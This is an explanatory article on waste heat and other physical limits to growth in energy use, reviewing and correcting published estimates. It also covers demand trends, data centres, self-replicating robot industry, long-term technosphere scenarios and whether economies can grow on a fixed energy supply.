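In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), geophysicist Dorian Abbot and legal scholar and economist Anup Malani checked Murphy's date against more detailed climate models. They used the start of a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate completely, as the limit instead of the boiling point, and found that 2.3% growth would reach it in about 300 years.

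The table below recalculates each limit from 2025 with growth of 2% a year.

| Work | Growth per year | Limit | Original estimate | Years from 2025 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budyko, 1969 | 5% (implied) | Waste heat equal to absorbed sunlight | under 200 years | 440 |
| Von Hoerner, 1975 | 7% | 1 K | about 2050 | 220 |
| Chaisson, 2008 | 2% (implied) | 10 K | 350 years | 340 |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 2% | 12 K | 2370 | 350 |
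| Murphy | 2.3% | 100 °C | just over 400 years | 470 |
| Abbot and Malani | 2.3% | Runaway greenhouse | about 300 years | 320 to 360 |

When the estimates assume the same growth rate, most of the remaining differences between them come from the choice of limit. They use the same physics, and the later ones mostly repeat the earlier calculation with new data, so their agreement is not evidence that energy use will keep growing.

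### Two baseline temperatures

Nachtrieb and Smith calculated their boiling date from 255 K, the temperature at which the planet radiates to space, but greenhouse gases keep the surface 33 K warmer, at 288 K. Heating a planet without greenhouse gases from 255 K to boiling takes about 860 watts per square metre, while heating the real surface from 288 K takes about 430. Starting from 255 K therefore doubles the power limit, but at 2.3% growth it delays the boiling date by only 30 years.

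Murphy avoids this error by calculating the radiating temperature and then adding 33 K for greenhouse gases. The formula used here, in which the greenhouse effect strengthens as the surface warms, gives a boiling date about eight years earlier than Murphy's.

Murphy makes a different mistake in the same article when comparing waste heat with climate change. Murphy divides humanity's energy use by the area of Earth's disc, which gives 0.1 watts per square metre, then compares the result with a heat imbalance of about 1 watt per square metre, which is averaged over the whole surface. Dividing both by the whole surface would make waste heat about a thirtieth of the imbalance, rather than a tenth. At 2.3% growth, the mistake puts the date when waste heat rivals climate change about 60 years too early.

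The baseline problem is more serious in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), which adds waste heat to an economic growth model. The paper's temperature equation has no greenhouse term, yet the paper sets the strength of the waste-heat term so that the equation gives 288 K in 2022. Sunlight alone gives 255 K, so waste heat has to supply the other 33 K. The main simulations show 1 to 2 K of warming by 2100, but the energy balance gives less than 0.05 K for the same assumed growth. The paper's estimates of economic damage this century are therefore far too high.

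### How long could a growing civilisation last?

Balbi and Lingam apply the energy balance to any Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use. They assume that waste heat equals energy use and that the planet's albedo and the starlight it receives stay constant. They conclude that growth of about 1% a year would make such a planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

Those years are counted from the assumed start of industrial growth in about 1800, when people used some 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.7 terawatts. At 1% growth a year, energy use would reach the 6 K threshold after 970 years and the 42 K threshold after 1,180. But it has grown faster than that, and is already at the level 1% growth would have reached after about 340 years. At 1% growth from now on, the thresholds are therefore 625 and 840 years away, as shown in the first table.

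Balbi and Lingam also calculate a maximum lifetime for planets around different kinds of star. They start with a planet at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone, where water can just stay liquid, and add waste heat until the starlight and waste heat together match the starlight at the hot inner edge. At 1% growth or more, they find every lifetime is under 1,000 years. The same method gives a maximum Kardashev level of 0.85 to 0.9, which would mean no civilisation could reach Sagan's Type I on its home planet.

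The Kardashev level of 0.9 is almost certainly wrong. It corresponds to 1,000 terawatts, which would warm Earth by only 0.6 K according to Balbi and Lingam's own formula. Their 6 K threshold corresponds to a level of 1.00 and their 42 K threshold to 1.09.

The most likely cause is a missing unit conversion. For a star like the Sun, the usual boundaries of the habitable zone are about 0.34 and 1.01 times the sunlight Earth receives. The difference is 0.67, or about 910 watts per square metre. Putting 0.67 into the equation instead of 910 gives a level of 0.85, which is within the reported range. The correct value gives 1.17.

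The same correction raises the maximum lifetime at 1% growth from about 620 years to 1,350, and at 2% the maximum is about 680 years. The claim that every lifetime is under 1,000 years therefore fails at 1% growth, though 1,350 years is still very short compared with the age of a planet. That figure is also too high, because the method treats waste heat like sunlight, part of which the planet would reflect. For Earth, a maximum level of about 1.0 to 1.1 is more consistent with their thresholds.

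### How reliable is the simple formula?

The formula treats the planet as a single point with fixed clouds, ice and water vapour, but all three change as a planet warms. Balbi and Lingam tested it against Flanner's simulations for the United States and western Europe, using waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. Balbi and Lingam call this good agreement, although the simulated warming was 20 to 50% greater. The test is also rough, because the formula describes a whole planet and winds carry heat in and out of a region.

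Other comparisons also suggest that the formula underestimates warming. From historical records, Budyko estimated that a 1% change in sunlight changes the temperature by 1.1 °C, while the formula gives 0.7 °C. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre, which would cause 1.2 °C of warming by the formula. Climate scientists' central estimate is higher, at about 3 °C, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and because melting ice exposes darker ground and sea.

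If waste heat caused 2.5 times as much warming as the formula gives, the 6 K threshold would fall from 10,400 terawatts to about 4,100. At 2% growth, people would reach it in about 270 years instead of 315. Large errors in the climate model change the date by decades, as do large errors in the estimated size of a fuel stock.

The formula has a more basic flaw at very high temperatures, because it assumes that a hotter planet always sheds more heat. As the oceans warm, water vapour makes the air so opaque that further surface warming hardly increases the radiation reaching space. In the climate models that Abbot and Malani cite, the runaway greenhouse begins when sunlight increases by anywhere from 10% to more than 21%, depending mainly on how each model treats clouds.

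If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, as they assume, Earth could shed only about 12,000 to 25,000 terawatts more than it does now, or 600 to 1,200 times present energy use. The simple formula gives 7 to 14 K of warming for that much heat. The climate would become unstable long before energy use reached 88,000 terawatts, so the 42 K and boiling-point rows of the first table are much too high as ceilings.

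### Solar panels and reflected light

Burning fossil fuels and running nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Flanner and colleagues point out that wind and water power add almost no heat, because friction would have turned the motion of the air and water into heat anyway. Geothermal plants add a little by bringing heat to the surface faster than rock would conduct it.

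Solar power is a mixed case. Sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway becomes heat with or without a panel, and the panel only delays the change while people use the electricity. But dark panels also absorb light that the planet would have reflected into space, and this light is extra heat. If a panel reflects a share Aₚ of the light and the planet reflects A, the extra heat for each watt the panel absorbs is

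(A − Aₚ) / (1 − Aₚ)

If the planet reflects 30% of sunlight, a perfectly black solar panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it absorbs. A fusion reactor adds a full watt for each watt it releases. A civilisation that ran on black panels could therefore use about three times as much power as one that ran on fusion before the planet reached the same temperature, which would allow about 60 more years of 2% growth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that switching entirely to solar power would delay 12 K of warming from 2370 to about 2430, when collectors would cover 40% of the planet.

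This calculation assumes that people can use all the light the collectors absorb. A black panel that turns 20% of the light into electricity adds 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, while a nuclear plant adds about 3. By this measure, solar power only doubles the limit, which allows 35 more years of growth at 2% a year. Panels over dark ocean or forest would add less heat, and panels on pale desert sand could add more.

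Solar collectors that reflected as much light as the planet does now would add no heat. Even if they covered the whole Earth, they could absorb only 122,000 terawatts, so energy use could not grow past that. Perfectly black collectors over the same area would absorb all 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach Earth, but they would warm the surface by about 27 K, even by the simple formula. To go further, people would have to bring in sunlight that now misses Earth, and all of that energy would be added heat, as it is with fusion.

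### Efficiency, reflection and shade

More efficient machines would help only if people used less energy as a result, because the useful part of the energy ends up as heat too. Flanner and colleagues estimate that Earth's land and air absorb 99.9% of the light from an LED. If every service needed only a third of the energy, the heat would fall by two-thirds, but demand growing at 2% a year would cancel the gain in 55 years. The gain from a tenfold improvement would last 116 years.

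People could also offset the warming from waste heat by reducing the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Mullan and Haqq-Misra mention fine particles in the upper atmosphere and mirrors or lenses in orbit, and Balbi and Lingam add giant sunshades and even moving the planet to a wider orbit. Keeping out 1% of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs would offset about 1,200 terawatts of waste heat, nearly 60 times present energy use. That reduction could cancel all the warming from waste heat through the next two centuries of 2% annual growth in energy use.

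After that, the shade would have to grow as fast as energy use. Blocking a tenth of the sunlight would delay the 6 K threshold by only 39 years at 2% growth. Blocking all of it would delay the boiling point by about 20 years, which fits Abbot and Malani's statement that it would make little difference to the date, but it would delay the 6 K threshold by almost 130 years. In complete darkness, nobody could grow crops outdoors, and solar panels would produce nothing.

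Even partial shading would reduce the light available for solar power, so it suits a civilisation that runs on fusion better than one that runs on sunlight. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that the energy needed to make and maintain the shade could raise total energy use and so add to the heat. A civilisation that depended on a shade would have to keep it working permanently. If a shade that offset 10,400 terawatts of waste heat failed, the planet would immediately start to warm towards the 6 K threshold.

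## Will energy demand keep growing?

People would reach the planet's heat ceiling within a few centuries only if their energy use kept growing by 1 to 3% a year. It has grown by about 2.4% a year over the past 75 years, but by only 1.4% a year over the past ten. How long growth continues depends mainly on population and how much energy each person wants. Some writers expect much faster growth once machines can build more machines, and others argue that the laws of physics make growth unavoidable.

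### The record

According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand has increased sixfold in 75 years. The population grew a little more than threefold in that time, so energy use per person less than doubled.

| Decade | Average growth per year | Average increase per year (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1975 | 4.4% | 0.27 |
| 1975–1985 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 1985–1995 | 1.9% | 0.19 |
| 1995–2005 | 2.5% | 0.31 |
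| 2005–2015 | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| 2015–2025 | 1.4% | 0.25 |

These figures are approximate. Those up to 2015 come from bp's historical series, which uses the substitution method, and the last row comes from the Energy Institute's current series. The percentage growth rate has fallen by about two-thirds since the first decade, while the amount of energy added each year has shown no clear trend. Growth slowed after the oil shocks of the 1970s and sped up again when China industrialised.

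Energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* puts the increase at 10 EJ, or 0.32 terawatts. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) gives a lower figure, 1.3%, and attributes the slowdown from 2024 to a weaker world economy, less extreme temperatures and more efficient technology.

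Electricity use grew by about 3% in 2025, more than twice as fast as total energy use. But electricity use can rise while total energy use falls, as when drivers switch from petrol cars to electric ones.

### A straight line or an exponential curve?

Gurovich fitted a straight line and a 2.01% exponential curve to the data from 1965 to 2024, and each accounts for 98.7% of the variation. A standard statistical comparison favoured the line by 5.5 points, but the standard error was about 18, so the difference is too small to show which fits better.

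Sixty years is too short to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth. At 2% a year, energy use grows only a little more than threefold in that time, and such a short piece of an exponential curve is nearly straight. Both fits typically miss the yearly figures by about half a terawatt, and they differ from each other by only slightly more than that. Good and bad years also come in runs, so sixty yearly figures contain less information than sixty independent measurements would.

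The difference becomes obvious when the trends continue from the 20.8 terawatts of 2025:

| Year | Straight line, 0.244 terawatts a year | 1.4% a year | 2.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| 2100 | 39 | 59 | 93 |
| 2325 | 94 | 1,300 | 8,100 |

Growth in energy use over the most recent decade looks closer to the linear trend than to the exponential one. Energy use rose by 0.25 terawatts a year, almost exactly the slope of the linear trend. The total rise was 15%, whereas growth of 2.01% a year would have produced a rise of 22%. But ten years that include a pandemic are weak evidence about the next century. By 2050 the two trends should be far enough apart to tell which was closer.

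Gurovich draws several stronger conclusions, and most of them don't follow. Energy use did grow faster than 1% a year between 1965 and 2024, but that doesn't refute Kardashev's use of 1%, which was a cautious assumption about thousands of years. Gurovich also calls the growth "sub-exponential", which contradicts the finding that an exponential curve fits equally well.

Gurovich also objects to exponential growth because energy use fell in some years, such as 2009 and 2020, while an exponential curve always rises. The same objection applies to the straight line, which also always rises. Either can describe a trend, with individual years above or below it.

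The "conundrum" in the paper's title is that neither trend leads sensibly to a Type II civilisation. On the linear trend, energy use would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years to match the Sun's output, about 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich treats this as absurd, but it would only mean that humanity never becomes Type II. On the exponential trend, energy use would match the Sun's output in about the year 3547. Gurovich rules this out because waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable first, though that objection applies only to energy used on the planet.

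Gurovich divides world energy use by the Bitcoin network's rate of calculation to measure how efficiently civilisation turns energy into computation. This ratio fell by a factor of about 10¹⁴ between 2009 and 2024. World energy use changed by only about 30% in that time, so the ratio fell almost entirely because Bitcoin mining grew. It is therefore almost no help in predicting future energy demand.

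### Reasons for a slowdown

Population growth, which accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in energy use since 1950, will probably end this century. In the United Nations' 2024 projections, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly falls. After that, total energy use could keep growing only if the average person used more.

In the richest countries, energy use per person has stopped rising. By Cook's and Morris's estimates, the average American used about as much energy in 2000 as around 1970, and slightly less by 2017, at about 10,000 watts. Some of this levelling off is misleading, because factories that make goods for Americans have moved abroad, and the energy they use no longer counts as American.

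Total demand is growing slowly in these regions too. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, cites Energy Institute data showing that energy demand grew by 0.4% in North America and 0.7% in Europe in 2024. In 2025, though, growth in the United States was the second-highest this century, excluding recoveries from recessions. The IEA attributes this to data centres, busy factories and a cold winter.

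Studies of human needs suggest that people can live well on much less energy than Americans use. In 2022, Robert Jackson and colleagues compared energy use with health, income and other measures of well-being across 140 countries, and found little improvement above about 75 gigajoules per person a year, or 2,400 watts. The world average is close to that. In 2020, Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated that with very efficient technology and little inequality, 10 billion people could have decent housing, food, transport and health care on about 15 gigajoules each a year. Their figure is for energy delivered to users, so it leaves out losses in power stations and refineries.

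If 10.3 billion people used 75 gigajoules each, the world would need about 24.5 terawatts, only 18% more than in 2025. But these studies measure what people need, and many people want more than that. Americans use four times the level at which Jackson's team found the benefits fading, and few have chosen to cut back to it.

### Reasons for continued growth

People in poorer countries still use far less energy than the world average. About 730 million people have no electricity, according to the IEA. Indians used about 640 watts each in 2015. If India's current 1.46 billion people went from that level to the world average of 2,300 watts, they would add 2.4 terawatts to demand, or about ten years' growth at the present rate. The Asia-Pacific region already accounted for 65% of the growth in world energy demand in 2024.

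More efficient technology may save less energy than engineers expect because of the rebound effect. A machine that needs less energy is cheaper to run, so people use it more or spend the savings on something else that uses energy. More efficient steam engines, for example, were cheap enough to run in mills and on railways as well as at mines, and Britain burned far more coal.

In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the economy-wide rebound effect and concluded that it may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency improvements. The estimates vary widely because researchers can't observe how much energy an economy would have used without those improvements.

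New uses also add to demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that electricity use will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, and attributes the growth to industry, household appliances, air conditioning, heat pumps, electric vehicles and data centres. Heat pumps and electric vehicles mostly replace less efficient machines, while air conditioners and data centres mostly add to total energy use.

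These trends could keep demand growing for most of a century, but not long enough for it to reach the heat ceiling. If all 10.3 billion people used as much energy as an American does now, the world would need 103 terawatts, five times its present supply. Supply growing at 2% a year would reach that level in about 80 years, and the waste heat would warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree. Warming it by 6 K would take about a million watts per person, which is 100 times what an American uses and equal to the average output of a large wind turbine. Nothing in the history of rich countries since 1970 suggests that people will want that much, unless they find very different uses for energy.

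### Data centres

Computing for AI is one candidate for such a use, and it is growing fast from a low level. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In the IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), the main scenario of its November outlook, their electricity use reaches 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice the 2025 level.

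A thousand terawatt-hours is 3.6 EJ, or about 0.5% of the world's likely energy use in 2030. If power stations burned fuel to generate all of it, the share would be a little over 1%. If total energy use keeps growing by 1.4% a year, data centres will account for about 4% of the increase between 2025 and 2030. They matter much more to electricity companies, especially where many data centres share one grid.

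AI also shows how efficiency and total energy use can rise together. The IEA reports that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Total use is still rising because more people use AI and newer applications, such as agents that carry out long tasks, need more computing. Equipment shortages have made the forecasts of fastest growth over the next few years less likely, but the IEA thinks growth after 2030 could exceed its current projections.

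### Machines that build machines

Until now, the number of human workers has limited how fast industry can grow. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI and robots could remove this limit. If robots could do all physical work, they could build more robots, along with the factories and power plants those robots need, and the larger workforce could then build even more. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, and describe their paper as a rough note.

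They divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and other devices, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over all physical work. In the third, very small machines build things atom by atom.

To estimate how fast the robots could multiply at first, they used two methods:

1. American factories produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If all that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would cut this to a year or less.
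2. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as the best workers, might do six times as much, worth $240,000. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of new factories raises this to between one and two years, and replacing the engineers and managers with AI brings it back to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster as manufacturers gain experience. In other industries, costs have typically halved after one to five doublings of production. If robots cost half as much to make, the same workforce can build them twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson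 and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings.

They expect energy to set the final limit. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 so far, so reaching that number would take 30 doublings. At one doubling a year that is 30 years. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, it would be only

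3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) ≈ 6 years

Those robots would use 10,000 terawatts. That is more than twice what today's solar panels could produce if they covered all the world's land, and about enough to warm the planet by 6 K. If the process worked as described, people would reach the heat ceiling in decades rather than centuries. A lower limit would hardly change this, because a planet that could support only 1% as many robots would reach its limit just seven doublings sooner.

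The main physical objection concerns the later, faster doublings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *the industrial explosion* argues that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as it suggests, because of the energy needed to make the panels. Today's panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an industry that ran on them could double in about a year at best. This fits the initial estimate but not the later ones.

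Flies and rats are poor evidence here because they eat food that plants took months to grow. Duckweed is a better comparison because it lives on sunlight. It can double in about two days, so physics doesn't rule out doubling that fast. But unlike industry, duckweed is a thin film of living tissue that needs no mines or furnaces.

Materials could also run short. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. But people had decades to do so, and an industry that doubled every year would have only months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any machine or material that is slow to produce could hold back the rest.

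It is also uncertain whether anyone would want or allow so much industry. Davidson and Hadshar think rival states would compete to build it for military reasons, though they accept that people could choose to stop.

So far, growth has been much slower. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar power grew by about 30% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in 2.6 years. No existing set of machines can mine, manufacture and repair everything needed to copy itself. The argument therefore gives reason to doubt that energy use must grow slowly, but it is not yet evidence that energy use will grow fast.

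### Ten futures for the next thousand years

Extending a trend means choosing one growth rate and ignoring how societies might change. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) instead works out ten possible states of human civilisation a thousand years from now, to give examples of what astronomers might look for around other stars. A technosphere is the whole of a civilisation's technology, together with the energy and materials it uses.

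They began with every combination of a few broad features. A society could have scarce or plentiful resources, power held by one person, a few, everyone or no one, and a social order with or without a hierarchy. That gives 16 combinations. Each can be paired with any of 360 combinations of five features of technology, such as where most of it is and whether people plan its development, for a total of 5,760.

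The team then removed combinations whose features seemed inconsistent, such as rule by one person in a society without a hierarchy. The AI model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair of features, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions. They merged similar cases, which left ten scenarios. For each one, they wrote a history and worked out its population and land use.

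| Energy use after 1,000 years | Scenarios | Population | Power (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelled off above today's | Golden Age, Transhumanism, Out of Eden | 10 to 40 billion | 24 to 95 |
| Stable after a collapse | Living with the Land, Restoration | 0.4 to 4 billion | 1 to 10 |
| Repeated growth and collapse | Ouroboros | 30 billion before the next collapse | 70 |
| Growing by 0.12 to 0.35% a year | Big Brother is Watching, Wild West, Sword of Damocles | 30 to 200 billion | 70 to 480 |
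| Growing by 0.98% a year | Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | about 480,000 |

Energy use is still growing at the end of four of the ten scenarios, but only one has a growth rate close to the 1% a year that Kardashev assumed. In that scenario, conscious AI systems leave Earth and build across the solar system. In the other nine, total energy use stays well below the 1,700 terawatts that would warm Earth by 1 K, even though several include settlements on other worlds.

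Haqq-Misra and colleagues stress that the number of scenarios in each group does not measure how likely each outcome is. The scenarios also exclude some outcomes by assuming that humans have not died out or left the solar system, as Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) note in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, a follow-up on how telescopes might detect such civilisations.

The energy figures also depend heavily on the assumption that each person uses 75 gigajoules a year. The team chose this amount on the grounds that it is enough for a good life and that new needs and better efficiency would cancel out. Energy use in the scenarios can therefore grow only if the population does. But energy use per person has risen 13-fold since people lived by foraging. The scenarios show that a civilisation can last and advance without steady growth in energy use, but they can't show that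 people will be content with 75 gigajoules.

### Does physics force energy use to grow?

Some scientists think energy use tends to grow. In 1922 the American mathematician and biologist Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more energy, as long as some available energy remains unused. The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton later extended this idea, now known as the maximum power principle, to non-living systems.

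A related proposal is the law of maximum entropy production, according to which a system with several ways to release its energy takes the one that produces entropy fastest. Entropy increases when concentrated energy spreads out as heat. A system that releases heat at a rate P into surroundings at temperature T produces entropy at a rate P/T. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, tested the proposed law with silver particles and then applied it to civilisations.

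They put silver flakes or wires in alcohol between two electrodes and applied a voltage V through a resistor. The voltage pulled the particles into chains that conducted electricity. If the resistor has resistance Rₛ and the particles have resistance R, the heat released in the whole circuit is

P = V² / (Rₛ + R)

As the chains grew, R fell and P rose towards its maximum of V²/Rₛ. The final current averaged 96.6% of its possible maximum. When the physicists connected two samples side by side, usually only one formed a lasting chain, because that chain lowered the voltage across both. At high voltages, both samples could form chains.

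Han and colleagues see the same process in human history, with civilisations as structures that compete to use up energy. They write that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" for any long-lived technological civilisation. They predict that humanity, if it survives, will reach Type I within 200 to 500 years and Type II 3,000 to 10,000 years after that. But their graph extends growth of 1.5% a year and shows Type II only 1,500 years after Type I.

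The experiment supports much less than this. Ordinary circuit theory already predicts that the current will approach V/Rₛ once a good conductor forms, and that a conductor in one sample will lower the voltage across the other. The question about civilisations is whether people will keep wanting more energy or decide they have enough, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to wanting or deciding.

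Han and colleagues acknowledge that scientists still dispute the law and that it can become circular. A supporter can say that whatever rate a system reaches was the highest the circumstances allowed. Han and colleagues avoided this in the laboratory by calculating the maximum beforehand, but nobody can do that for a civilisation. If energy use per person levels off, a supporter can always attribute it to some constraint, such as people's preferences, and then the law predicts nothing.

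The law also gives little reason to expect a civilisation to run on the sunlight that reaches its planet. Earth turns the sunlight it absorbs into heat with or without solar panels, so the panels add little to the entropy Earth produces.

History doesn't fit a law of maximum growth very well either. People took a long time to start relying on coal, and energy use per person has levelled off in rich countries.

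Lotka's original idea is easier to defend because it depends on competition. A country that uses more energy may build a stronger army or a larger economy than its rivals. Davidson and Hadshar expect states to race to build robots for the same reason. But natural selection works by eliminating the losers, and countries that use little energy mostly survive. Competing countries can also agree on limits, as they have for some weapons and pollutants. Competition is a reason to expect some pressure towards higher energy use, but the strength of that pressure depends on politics rather than on a law of thermodynamics.

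## Can an economy keep growing on a fixed energy supply?

An economy could grow without using more energy each year, but only if people got more value from each joule. Economists measure an economy's size by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. World GDP has grown faster than energy use for decades, which is called relative decoupling. Growth on a fixed energy supply would need absolute decoupling, in which GDP rises while energy use stays flat or falls. The physicist Tom Murphy expects such growth to end within a century of energy use levelling off, while many economists see no such limit. Better machines and buildings could probably support growth of 1% a year for one or two centuries. After that, growth would depend on people finding value in new things that need very little energy.

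### Murphy's argument

Murphy argues in four steps:

1. Energy use must stop growing, because supply is limited and the planet can shed only so much heat.
2. Machines can't become more efficient than physics allows, so efficiency can support growth only for a while.
3. Any further growth must come from activities that use almost no energy, such as counselling or trading art. Energy, food and materials must then shrink towards zero as a share of the economy.
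4. People can't live without these goods, so their share will stop shrinking at some point, and then the rest of the economy will have to stop growing too.

Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when energy use levels off, and GDP keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. The physical share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. If the share could never fall below 25%, the economy could only double, which would take 30 years. If it could fall to 1%, the economy could grow 50-fold over 170 years. Murphy uses the 25% floor as an example and admits it is arbitrary.

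In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a reconstruction of a dinner conversation with an economics professor, Murphy argues that energy's share of GDP has a floor. If energy became extremely cheap, Murphy says, one person could buy all of it and raise the price. The economist eventually accepts a floor of 1%. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy sets the floor at 5% for the sake of argument and concludes that the other 95% of the economy could not grow either.

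### How much more efficient can machines become?

A process that now runs at 20% of its physical limit can improve fivefold at most. If its efficiency rises by 1% a year, it reaches the limit after

ln(5) / ln(1.01) = 162 years

An economy growing at 2% a year becomes about five times larger in 81 years. On a fixed energy supply, it would then have to produce about five times as much per unit of energy. Murphy's figures in Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011) show that many machines have less room than this to become more efficient.

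| Technology | Performance in 2011 | Physical limit | Possible improvement | Years at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 90% | 100% | 1.1 times | 11 |
| Fuel-burning or nuclear power station | 30–40% | 80% | 2 to 2.7 times | 70–100 |
| Refrigerator (cooling rating) | 12 | 36 | 3 times | 110 |
| LED lamp (lumens per watt) | 60–80 | 251 | 3 to 4 times | 115–145 |

A heat engine can turn at most 1 − T꜀/Tₕ of its heat into work, where Tₕ and T꜀ are the temperatures of its hot and cold ends in kelvins. A power station operating between 1,500 K and room temperature can therefore be at most 80% efficient. Lighting has already made most of its possible progress. Lamps in the European Union's top efficiency class now give at least 210 lumens per watt, so they can improve by at most another 20% before reaching Murphy's limit.

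Engines and power stations that run on heat consume about two-thirds of the world's energy, so Murphy expects overall efficiency to double at most, which would take 70 years at 1% a year. But his estimate covers only the machines that convert energy. People can also need less of what those machines deliver. A well-insulated house stays warm with very little heat, and a lighter car needs less force to move. In 2011, Jonathan Cullen and colleagues estimated that practical changes like these to buildings, vehicles and equipment could save 73% of the world's energy, a nearly fourfold improvement. Together with Murphy's doubling, that would allow about 200 years of progress at 1% a year.

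### Can other things replace energy?

Economists reply that GDP measures value, which is not a physical quantity. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets one basketball game entertain millions of people instead of a few thousand. People can also switch their spending to things that take fewer resources to produce.

A vital good can be cheap, because its price depends on what people will pay for a little more of it, not on what they would pay to avoid losing all of it. Anyone who tried to buy up all the world's energy would drive up its price long before they succeeded. Air is vital but free because there is more of it than anyone wants. Energy under a fixed limit would be scarce, so its price would probably rise. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes the mainstream view that higher prices lead people to use a scarce resource more efficiently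 or replace it, but cautions that prices also depend heavily on other things.

Robin Hanson's reply in *Murphy on Growth Limits* is that growth can continue even if energy's share of the economy never falls. Hanson uses a formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

U = Eᵃ × N¹⁻ᵃ

Here U is the value people get, E is energy, N is everything else, and a is the share of income that goes to energy. Suppose a is 5%, energy is fixed and N grows by 2% a year. U then grows by 1.9% a year forever, and energy's share stays at 5% because its price rises as fast as incomes. People have more each year in this example, although Murphy calls such price rises mere inflation. A minimum share for energy is therefore not enough to stop growth.

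Hanson's formula assumes that other things can replace energy fairly easily, however scarce it becomes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of energy rises by 1% relative to everything else, people cut their use of it by about σ% relative to everything else. In the Cobb–Douglas formula σ is 1. If σ is less than 1 and energy is fixed, output has a ceiling even if everything else grows without limit. In the standard formula with a constant σ, output can grow at most by a factor of

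a^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where a is now energy's share of income at the start. The table assumes a starting share of 5%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible growth in output | Years to get there at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 times | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 150 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 times | 600 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | |

These times are minimums, because growth would slow down near the ceiling. By then people would be spending almost all their income on energy, and that expense would end growth. Murphy and the economists therefore disagree mainly about how easily other things can replace energy. In 2021, John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated from American data that firms can hardly replace energy at short notice but can save a good deal of it over decades by inventing better machines. Such estimates come from a time when energy use was growing and most machines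 were far from their physical limits, so they may not apply to a world close to those limits.

Shipping shows both sides of the problem. In a 2014 *New York Times* article, the economist Paul Krugman pointed out that slower ships burn much less fuel, so the economy could grow while using less energy. Common Dreams (2014) dismissed this as abstract theory with little relation to reality. A ship's engine power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, which means that the freight a fleet can carry is proportional to

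(fuel)^(1/3) × (number of ships)^(2/3)

This is a Cobb–Douglas formula, so in theory freight could grow for ever on a fixed supply of fuel. But carrying 100 times as much freight on the same fuel would take 1,000 times as many ships, each sailing at a tenth of the speed, and building ships takes energy. Murphy's argument is strongest here, because substitutes for energy usually take energy to make.

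Endless growth would therefore have to come from knowledge and quality rather than more physical goods. In an epilogue to the dinner conversation, Murphy accepts that life could keep improving on a fixed energy supply, perhaps for thousands of years, but doubts that it could improve by 2% a year. Hanson also doubts that growth can last forever, because better designs become harder to find and add less to people's enjoyment.

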